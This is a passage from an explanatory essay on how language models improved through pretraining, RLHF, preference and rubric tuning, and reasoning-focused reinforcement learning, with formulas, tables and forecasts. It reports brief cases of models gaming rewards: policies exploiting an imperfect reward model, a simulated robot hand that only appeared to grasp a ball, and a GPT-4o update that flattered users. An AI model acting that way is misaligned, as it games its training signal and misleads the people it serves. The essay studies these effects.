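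Evidence from other developers is thinner. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's sample, with the same tokenizer, and got 0.819, which its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, compares to the base of GPT-5.6 Sol. Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind, wrote at the launch of Gemini 3 in November 2025 that pretraining had delivered a drastic jump, with "no walls in sight". That was three months before the break in OpenAI's curve, so the flat years may have had more to do with OpenAI than with pretraining itself, though Vinyals was writing about his own product on launch day. Google has not published the training compute of Gemini 3 or Gemini 4, or a loss comparable with OpenAI's.

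Anthropic's models are even harder to place. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could see a step change at Claude Mythos. METR, which also had access to internal models, found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. These measures are of finished systems, so they do not isolate the contribution of pretraining. Anthropic has released neither training compute nor losses. Mowshowitz points out that it recently went public and is in a legally required quiet period until 14 December, which may be one reason.

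OpenAI has not published the compute behind GPT-6 Astra either, so outsiders cannot check Epoch AI's prediction that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer's article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Most of the sceptics it interviews argue instead, as does Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta, that scaling language models will not by itself produce human-level intelligence. That could be true even if the loss keeps falling at the expected rate.

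## Instruction tuning with human feedback, from 2017

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text, which often isn't what a user wants. Asked how to get a wine stain out of a carpet, it might add three more household questions, because many web pages are lists of such questions. GPT-3's users got round this by putting solved examples into the prompt. Instruction tuning trains the model a little further on requests paired with good replies, so that the request alone is enough. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds training on people's judgements of the model's own replies. Both methods give developers a new input to increase, human judgement, though it is less obvious that more of it makes a model more capable.

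### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

RLHF started with simulated robots and video games. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its parameters to make high-reward actions more likely. Someone has to define the reward, which is easy for a game with a score and hard for a task such as walking gracefully. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour and choose the better one. A second network learned to predict these choices and supplied the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to train complex new behaviours.

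*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) added human demonstrations as a starting point. Imitation alone cannot take a system far beyond its teacher, but people can recognise play that is better than their own, so training on their comparisons can take it further.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the procedure to summaries of Reddit posts. People picked the better of two summaries of the same post, and a reward model learned to predict their picks. The team then trained the summarising model to score highly on the reward model, and could repeat the cycle with summaries from the improved model.

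Another line of work used no human preferences. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Google researchers rephrased more than 60 existing language datasets as instructions, such as a request to translate a sentence into Chinese, and fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on the mixture. To test whether the resulting model, FLAN, had learned to follow instructions in general, they evaluated it on whole types of task withheld from training. It did substantially better than the untuned model.

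*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) combined instructions and human preferences to train OpenAI's InstructGPT. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. The survey *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023) describes it as GPT-3.5 with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. RLHF was already five years old by then, though ChatGPT looked like a sudden advance to the public.

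### The three steps

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors selected through a screening test. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website.

1. Contractors wrote good replies to prompts, and GPT-3 trained on about 13,000 of these demonstrations by ordinary next-token prediction.
2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine replies from the model. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the rankings.
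3. The model from step 1 answered about 31,000 more prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO made high-scoring answers more likely, in small steps.

The reward model reads a prompt and a reply and produces a single number, r. For every pair of replies to the same prompt, training lowers the loss

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

where r_w is the score of the reply the contractor preferred, r_l is the score of the other one, and σ is the logistic function with a ceiling of 1. The term σ(r_w − r_l) is the probability that the reward model gives to the contractor's actual choice. If both replies score the same, this is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred reply is ahead by 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13, and if it is behind by 2, the loss is 2.13. Rankings use the contractors' time well, since four replies contain 6 pairs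 and nine contain 36. So 33,000 prompts yield somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

In step 3, training maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model of step 1:

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives reply y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the step 1 model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a reply ten times as likely, the logarithm is 2.3, and with a β of 0.1 its reward falls by 0.23. The reward model was trained on only a limited range of replies, so without a penalty the model in training can drift towards strange text that happens to score well.

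This training also made the model worse at some older benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by mixing some ordinary pretraining text into step 3, and contractors liked the replies just as much.

### A small tuned model against a large untuned one

Contractors compared replies to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt with solved examples, which two of the researchers had each spent an hour trying to perfect.

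A separate group who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the contractors who had, which suggests the contractors weren't simply rewarding a model trained on their own taste. The results were also similar whether people had written the prompts for InstructGPT or for GPT-3. When OpenAI tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN data, InstructGPT beat the tuned model 78% of the time, probably because classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers asked for.

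If people's choices follow the reward model's formula, InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 corresponds to a lead of 1.73 in score, and its 71% win rate over GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt corresponds to a lead of 0.90. By that rough measure, the prompt closed about half of the gap without any training, so GPT-3 could already produce at least half of what contractors liked.

Win rates are also a poor basis for finding S-curves, because steady improvement can produce one. If a model's score rises by a fixed amount each year while its rival's stays constant, the same formula gives a win rate that follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%.

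Disagreement between people sets another limit. Contractors agreed with each other on which reply was better 72.6% of the time, so the best possible predictor of one contractor's choice would be right about 73% of the time if the disagreement is concentrated in toss-ups, and 84% if it is spread evenly. The reward models reached 72.4% for the contractors they had trained on and 69.6% for others. They may have been close to the limit set by human disagreement, much as ImageNet classifiers were.

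### Exam scores before and after tuning

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it tested how RLHF affected the model's ability. On the multiple-choice parts of OpenAI's exam collection, the model averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after.

The 0.3-point difference in exam scores between tuned and untuned GPT-4 supports the view that tuning makes existing ability usable and adds hardly any. If progress is the sum of stacked S-curves, the curve for human feedback would be almost invisible on a chart of exam scores. It would be large on a chart of user preference, because few people would choose to work with the untuned model.

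Lack of tuning probably hurts a model's results least on multiple-choice exams. OpenAI put solved questions into the prompt, and the model then mostly had to pick a letter. The comparison is weak evidence about long tasks, where a model that strays from the request fails even if it has the relevant knowledge.

Factual accuracy is the best candidate for a real gain. On customer tasks that required sticking to a given text, such as summarising it, GPT-3 made up information in 41% of its answers and InstructGPT in 21%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. This could reflect a change in behaviour more than new knowledge, since an untuned model imitates web text, including its misconceptions.

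The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT was an exception. It was slightly less truthful than the untuned GPT-3 of the same size, even though people preferred its replies to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Because preference can rise when ability does not, a chart of this method's gains in preference should not be read as a chart of gains in what models can do.

### When more optimisation makes replies worse

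Training against a reward model can also go too far. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a model keeps training against an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so the researchers replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against one of the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

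They measured distance from the starting model by the KL divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the replies that the changed model gives, and used its square root, d. The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n, which involves no training. The model writes n replies, and the system keeps the one with the highest score from the small reward model. In that case the KL divergence is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score follows

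R(d) = d(a − bd)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model, and the starting model's score is zero. The slope of this curve is a − 2bd. It reaches zero at d = a/2b, where the score peaks at a²/4b. At d = a/b, twice that distance, the whole gain has disappeared. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or about 150 replies.

| Replies to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gold score R |
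| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to 60,000, so the formula successfully predicted the later results. One of their test questions was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 replies to choose from, a small reward model picked "A sponge". With 100, it picked a confused sentence about a tornado, which it scored far higher than the sponge and the gold model scored far lower. Results for single questions are noisy, however. With 30,000 replies, the small model picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored even higher than the sponge, so the gold model is not an ideal judge either.

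For reinforcement learning, the formula is R(d) = d(a − b log d), with different constants. The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The formula cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

Neither formula describes an S-curve, because the first steps bring the largest gains and the score falls after the peak. More compute is still available at that point, but using it against the same reward model lowers the score.

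Developers can move the peak by improving the reward model. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons and more parameters both helped. The constants changed roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size, so each equal improvement required multiplying the size by the same factor, which is saturation in the third sense, rising cost.

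Fresh human judgements also help. If a developer covers the distance d in k rounds, training a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of b × d × log k, assuming the constants stay the same. In these experiments, the drift penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not raise the peak, although this may depend on the training settings.

The researchers compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a better score, improved less, and peaked at nearly the same distance. If this holds for other sizes, human feedback adds less to a model with better pretraining, at least as measured by the gold model.

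Real people can also misjudge what they see, which this experiment leaves out. In an early test of learning from human feedback, a simulated robot hand learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Even a perfect model of the raters' judgments would have rewarded that.

### How far a thousand examples go

Gains from demonstrations level off even sooner than gains from comparisons. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, about 750,000 tokens in all, with no reinforcement learning. Most of the examples came from question-and-answer sites and how-to articles, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves.

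On 300 prompts, people judged LIMA's replies as good as or better than DaVinci003's 65% of the time and GPT-4's 43% of the time. DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, started from a different base model than LIMA, so that comparison mixes the effects of tuning and pretraining. Alpaca offers a fairer test because it started from the same LLaMA model as LIMA. It was tuned on 52,000 examples, and people still tended to prefer LIMA.

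In a follow-up with a 7-billion-parameter model, using up to 16 times as many examples did not improve the replies, but using better examples raised their scores by half a point on a six-point scale. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which style to use. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. Adding 30 sample conversations raised the share of excellent dialogue turns from 45.2% to 76.1%, which would be hard to explain if the model had to learn conversation from scratch.

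During this training, the loss on held-out text got worse while the replies got better. OpenAI saw the same when it trained InstructGPT on demonstrations. Held-out loss tracks pretraining well but is misleading for tuning, so a loss curve from one stage can't simply be extended into the other.

The researchers concede that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt often produced a weak reply from LIMA, and that good examples take a great deal of effort to write. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews later work and finds that much of the difference between base and tuned models lies in a small set of stylistic tokens. It also argues that the ability to reason may be less superficial.

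### What has replaced human feedback since 2022

Direct preference optimization, which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model. The best possible solution to step 3 makes each reply's probability proportional to π₀ × exp(r/β). Solving this for the reward r gives β log(π/π₀) plus a constant, which cancels in a comparison of two replies to the same prompt. A developer can therefore replace r with β log(π/π₀) in the reward model's loss and train the language model directly on human choices, without reinforcement learning.

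This made preference tuning simpler but did not remove the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that replies also get worse when such methods push a model too far from its starting point. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. GPT-4 judged the replies in place of humans, so the evidence is again indirect.

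Another change was to replace human raters with AI. Anthropic trained its first Claude models with feedback from an AI system that judged replies against written principles. In LIMA's evaluation, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 78% to 79% of the time, about as often as human raters agreed with each other (78% to 82%), which suggests why this can work. AI judges cost far less per comparison, so getting enough judgements is no longer the main limit, and making sure they are right becomes the harder problem.

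More recently, developers have turned to rubrics, lists of written criteria for a good reply. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as

r(x, y) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

where s_k is the score of reply y on criterion k and w_k is that criterion's weight. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advising an emergency call, 3 for not guessing a diagnosis and 2 for asking about other symptoms. A reply that does the first two earns 8 of 10. Usually another language model checks the criteria.

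*Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) places rubrics between subjective preferences and answers that a program can check, such as those in mathematics. Rubrics make the reward easier to inspect, but a model can still exploit a badly written one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the reward now depends heavily on the quality of the checking model.

The published experiments are small. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 320 prompts and spent about $12 on the judge. The model's average rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then declined. In the over-optimisation Gao described, the training score keeps rising while the true quality falls, so unstable training is a likelier cause of this decline.

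*Rubricon* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,204 health prompts with machine-written rubrics. On 500 other prompts graded with experts' rubrics, the model scored higher than a copy trained on a rival method's rubrics. The same judge model graded responses in both training and testing, so part of the gain over an untrained model could come from learning what that judge accepts.

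By 2026 human feedback was one source of reward among several, alongside rubrics and checkable answers. Developers train with checkable answers to raise scores in mathematics and coding. The leading companies do not publish the mix of rewards behind their flagship models, so outsiders cannot tell how much still depends on people's choices. OpenAI was still using human feedback in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release because the model had begun to flatter its users. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

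## Test-time compute and reasoning models, 2022 to 2026

Tuning with human feedback mostly made a model's existing abilities easier to use. The next large gains on hard problems came from letting a model compute for longer before answering and training it to use the extra computation well. OpenAI released the first widely known model built around both ideas, o1-preview, in September 2024, but researchers had been testing the underlying techniques since 2022.

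### Chain of thought

A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. If it must answer a word problem immediately, all the work has to fit into one pass through its layers. Writing intermediate steps first gives it another pass for each extra token, and attention lets later passes use the steps already written. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought.

In 2022 a Google team added solved examples to the prompt, with each step written out. On a set of grade-school math word problems, this raised the accuracy of PaLM, Google's largest language model, from about 18% to 57% without further training. Small models gained little, because the steps they wrote were fluent but wrong. Another team found that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" was often enough to get a model to write out its steps.

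### Sampling many answers and choosing one

Language models pick each token partly at random, so the same question can lead to different chains of thought. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, ten independent attempts give a 40% chance of at least one correct answer, and 64 attempts give a 96% chance. The pass@k score is this chance for k attempts, averaged over all the problems in a test, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

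The simplest way to choose among the sampled answers is a majority vote, which works when the correct answer comes up more often than any single wrong one. With a vote over 40 chains per question, PaLM reached about 74% on the same word problems. A trained scoring model can also choose the answer, as in the best-of-n experiments with human preferences, and for computer code a program can run tests.

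How well a model's answers are checked can matter as much as how many it generates. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), a version of o1 with extra programming training competed in that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, which allows 50 submissions for each of six problems. It scored 213 points when OpenAI chose the submissions using tests and a learned score, and would have averaged 156 if they had been chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI needed no selection method in that case because the contest's own judging checked the answers.

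In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues compared using extra computation at answer time with using a bigger model. On competition mathematics, they varied the method with the difficulty of the question, sometimes sampling new attempts and sometimes having the model revise earlier ones. Where the small model already had some chance of success, this could beat a model about 14 times larger. On the hardest questions, extra attempts helped very little and more pretraining worked better. The balance also depends on how many questions the model answers, because a developer pays for training once and for test-time compute on every question.

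### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses samples to update the model, which sampling alone leaves unchanged. A program, rather than a reward model, scores the samples. In *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture from his course on post-training, Lambert gives the example of adding the prime numbers below 20, where the reward is 1 if the model's final answer is 77. For coding tasks, the reward is 1 if the generated code passes its tests.

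A common algorithm, GRPO, works like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, often 8 or 16.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward r of 1 or 0.
3. The computer calculates each answer's advantage, (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards).
4. Gradient descent makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, in limited steps.

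If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Lambert points out that the main ideas predate o1. He thinks they work now because training has become more stable, mathematics and code give clean signals, and base models became good enough around 2024. If he is right about the base models, this method could not have progressed quickly until pretraining had advanced far enough.

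The Chinese company DeepSeek published the clearest demonstration of reinforcement learning for reasoning on 20 January 2025. It trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first showing it example solutions. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, rose from about 16% to more than 70%. The answers also grew much longer, though DeepSeek had not rewarded length. DeepSeek trained the main model, R1, briefly on examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning, and then trained smaller models to imitate it, a method called distillation.

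R1's reinforcement learning cost little compared with pretraining. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (May 2025) puts it at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or $1 million, which is 20% of the cost of pretraining the base model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives 3.75% for R1-Zero. The two models are different, and Epoch AI was estimating from outside the company, so R1's share could well be the lower figure.

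### Separating training compute from test-time compute

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts, one showing accuracy on the AIME rising with the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other with the compute used for each answer. The final scores reflect both kinds of compute.

| Model, AIME 2024 (% correct) | One answer | Majority vote of 64 | Best of 1,000, by a learned score |
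| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 | |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 56.7 | |
| o1 | 74.4 | 83.3 | 93 |

Sampling 64 answers instead of one added 4 points for GPT-4o and 9 for o1, so most of the difference between them does not come from the number of samples. But o1 uses far more computation than GPT-4o even for a single answer, because it reasons for much longer first. The first column therefore doesn't isolate the effect of training either.

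Voting also helps less on some tests than on others. On GPQA's science questions, voting over 64 answers raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, probably because o1 gives the same wrong answer most of the time when it lacks the knowledge.

### A sigmoid for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues, a team led from Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) to find out how accuracy grows with reinforcement-learning compute. They kept 1,000 mathematics problems out of training. Every 100 training steps, the model answered each of these 16 times, and the team recorded the share of correct answers. They fitted the results to

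R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent so far, R(C) is the accuracy at that point, R₀ is the starting accuracy, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which accuracy is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets the steepness of the curve. The formula is a logistic function with the logarithm of compute in place of time.

Going from 10% to 90% of the gain requires 81^(1/B) times as much compute. With B = 2, close to what the team measured for its best recipe in one set of runs, that is 9 times as much. The next table uses the invented values R₀ = 30%, A = 65%, C_mid = 5,000 GPU-hours and B = 2.

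| GPU-hours | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 31.3 |
| 5,000 | 47.5 |
| 10,000 | 58.0 |
| 20,000 | 62.9 |
| 50,000 | 64.7 |
| 100,000 | 64.9 |

In this example the last 50,000 GPU-hours buy about a quarter of a percentage point.

To test the sigmoid formula, the team trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A sigmoid fitted to the results up to 50,000 hours gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and the real curve levelled off near 65%. A power law like those used for pretraining, fitted to the same data, gave a ceiling of 100%. When the team dropped the first few thousand hours from the fit, the power law's ceiling fell to 74%, while the sigmoid's stayed at 64.5%. Three repeat runs of a smaller experiment suggested an error margin of about 2 points.

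The result is good, but the prediction covered only a doubling of compute, and the curve had probably begun to bend well before 50,000 hours, which makes a ceiling much easier to estimate. The data also look less like an S-curve than the formula suggests, because accuracy rose quickly and almost in a straight line for roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which the team left out of the fits. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that gains from reinforcement learning flatten, but weak evidence that they start slowly.

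The ceiling also depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers and using larger batches also raised it. A bigger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Other choices, such as how the processors share the work, mostly changed how fast a model approached its ceiling. Some popular recipes broke down before reaching a ceiling. The starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours because too many of its answers ran over the length limit.

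Khatri and colleagues kept the model and the set of problems fixed, and nearly all of the problems were mathematical. They do not yet have a formula for how the ceiling changes with model size, pretraining or the supply of problems, and forecasting the next generation would require one.

### Forecasts of a slowdown

In May 2025, Epoch AI argued that reasoning compute could not keep growing tenfold every few months for long. OpenAI had trained o3 with ten times the reasoning compute of o1 and released it four months after o1. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had written in January that raising spending on reasoning training from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. R1's reasoning training used 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the largest training runs used 10^26, about 170 times as much. If reasoning compute grew tenfold every three to five months, it would close that gap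 in seven to eleven months. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI thought progress might slow as well.

It also listed limits unrelated to chips. Developers might run out of suitable problems, the skills might not carry over to work without checkable answers, and research costs might far exceed the cost of the final run. Even so, it concluded that o3 was very likely below the ceiling.

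That October, the philosopher Toby Ord took a much more pessimistic view in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, based on the slopes of OpenAI's two charts for o1. Both charts seem to cover a hundredfold range of compute. Over that range, longer answers raised the model's score from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that the second slope is half the first, so going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

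A check supports that step. The charts imply a factor of about 4,300 if accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and about 11,000 if it follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. Ord found further support in a later OpenAI chart, where accuracy rose from roughly 26% to 88% as compute increased 10,000-fold between early versions of o1 and o3.

His next inference is less reliable. He cites two estimates that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, the typical increase between GPT generations, takes about 1,000 times more test-time compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as test-time compute, matching one generation would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute. This combines rough conversion rates from different models and tests, and an error in either rate changes the answer by a large factor.

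The cost argument depends less on these slopes. As with GPT-5's post-training, scaling up this stage is cheap only while it is a small part of the budget.

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining compute | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Total after a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8 |
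| 100% | 2.00 | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 11.0 | 101 | 9.2 |

In July 2025 xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had already reached the third row. Ord thought the other leading companies were close behind, and that another tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

Ord also argued that most of the early gains came from longer answers. In his view, training improved performance somewhat at a given length, but it mainly let the model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. That training stage added perhaps 1% to the cost of building the model, but using 30 times the tokens makes every answer cost about 30 times as much.

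OpenAI's charts and Meta's experiments seem to differ on how quickly performance rises with compute. In OpenAI's charts, compute has to grow by a factor of thousands to produce a rise that takes about nine times more compute in Meta's experiments. This is probably because the Meta team kept one model and one set of problems, while OpenAI presumably changed both the problems and the methods between early o1 and o3. If so, OpenAI's long straight line could be several short S-curves joined together, although no public information can confirm it.

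### Replies to Ord and the cost of inference

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with much of Ord's analysis, including that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer outputs. But it gives reasons to doubt the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axes of its charts, the slopes are estimated from a handful of points, and better algorithms can change them. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of plain GRPO, though at much lower compute than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning compute efficiently while it was such a small part of the total cost.

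Epoch AI argues that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost between $500 and $2,000 in two years.

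Epoch AI concedes that part of this price decline may be an illusion, because companies make cheap models by distilling expensive ones, and distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the progress at the top had come from models that cost more to run. A user who always wants the best model therefore benefits little from falling prices for last year's abilities. In *Is a compute crunch coming*, Epoch AI expects the gap between frontier and older abilities to widen if chips become scarce, with prices rising at the frontier and everyday users moving to smaller models.

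*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a higher bill for running a model is not enough to show inference scaling. Suppose a one-hour task costs $100 when a person does it and $10 when a model does. If a newer model completes an eight-hour task for $80, its bill is eight times higher, but it still costs a tenth as much as the person. Redwood would call this inference scaling only if the model's cost rose as a share of the human cost. It suspects that most progress in 2025 came without such a rise, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The distinction is useful, but the graphs that illustrate it use invented data, so the claim about 2025 is a guess.

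### New ability or better odds

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested models on mathematics, code and problems with images before and after reinforcement learning, allowing up to hundreds of attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then passed them when both had tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised accuracy with one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

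For example, on a hypothetical test with two problems, a model might solve problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2% before training. After training, it might solve A in 90% of attempts but never solve B.

| Attempts allowed | Score before training (%) | Score after training (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | 45 |
| 4 | 42 | 50 |
| 16 | 64 | 50 |
| 256 | 99.7 | 50 |

The team checked whether the base models were just guessing. They read one base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest grade-school math problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain for 24 of them. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the reasoning written by the model trained with reinforcement learning. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce correct reasoning it was already capable of, but doesn't add new reasoning. By contrast, a model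 distilled from R1's written reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, blame the groups in which every answer is wrong, because problems just beyond a model's ability then produce an advantage of zero. The team used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of each model's ability, gave the model a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near that limit, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. They repeated this cycle three times on each of five models. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points, much as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

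This doesn't really refute the earlier finding, because using the teacher's solutions involves a small amount of distillation, and Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation adds ability. A better counterexample might be ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a small model for 16,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues report that it found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training or multi-step work with tools would change their result.

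Long tasks weaken the distinction. If a task takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right with probability 0.9, it succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. At 0.99, it succeeds 37% of the time. The first model could already produce each correct step, but it was too unreliable to use for the task. Epoch AI similarly argues that reinforcement learning has enabled models to complete some tasks that earlier models could not complete with any amount of test-time compute.

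If the Tsinghua team is broadly right about shorter problems, the S-curve for reasoning depends on the one for pretraining, because pretraining determines how much ability reinforcement learning can bring out. This fits the Meta experiments, in which the larger model had a higher ceiling. It also fits a finding Lambert takes from Xiaomi's MiMo model, that the share of mathematics and code in pretraining limited what reinforcement learning could achieve.

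### The forecasts against the models of 2026

In 2024, GPT-4o could solve about a tenth of the AIME, the math contest that made o1 famous. By the following spring, o3 scored close to 90% on a version of it. The benchmark was saturated in less than a year, while reasoning models were still improving on harder tests.

The slowdown has not yet appeared in measures of capability. The best score on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks has risen linearly since the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

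Epoch AI also predicted that the growth of reasoning compute would slow to the pace of total compute by about 2026, and Ord predicted that further tenfold increases would become expensive. No leading developer publishes how much compute it uses for reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell whether that growth has slowed. Both predictions about compute could be correct even if models keep improving for other reasons.

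Ord wrote that pretraining scaling had stalled and that longer answers were the last way left to turn more compute into better performance. But reinforcement learning can achieve more when it starts from a better base model, so an estimate based on o1 and o3 could understate the gains of a company that improves both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

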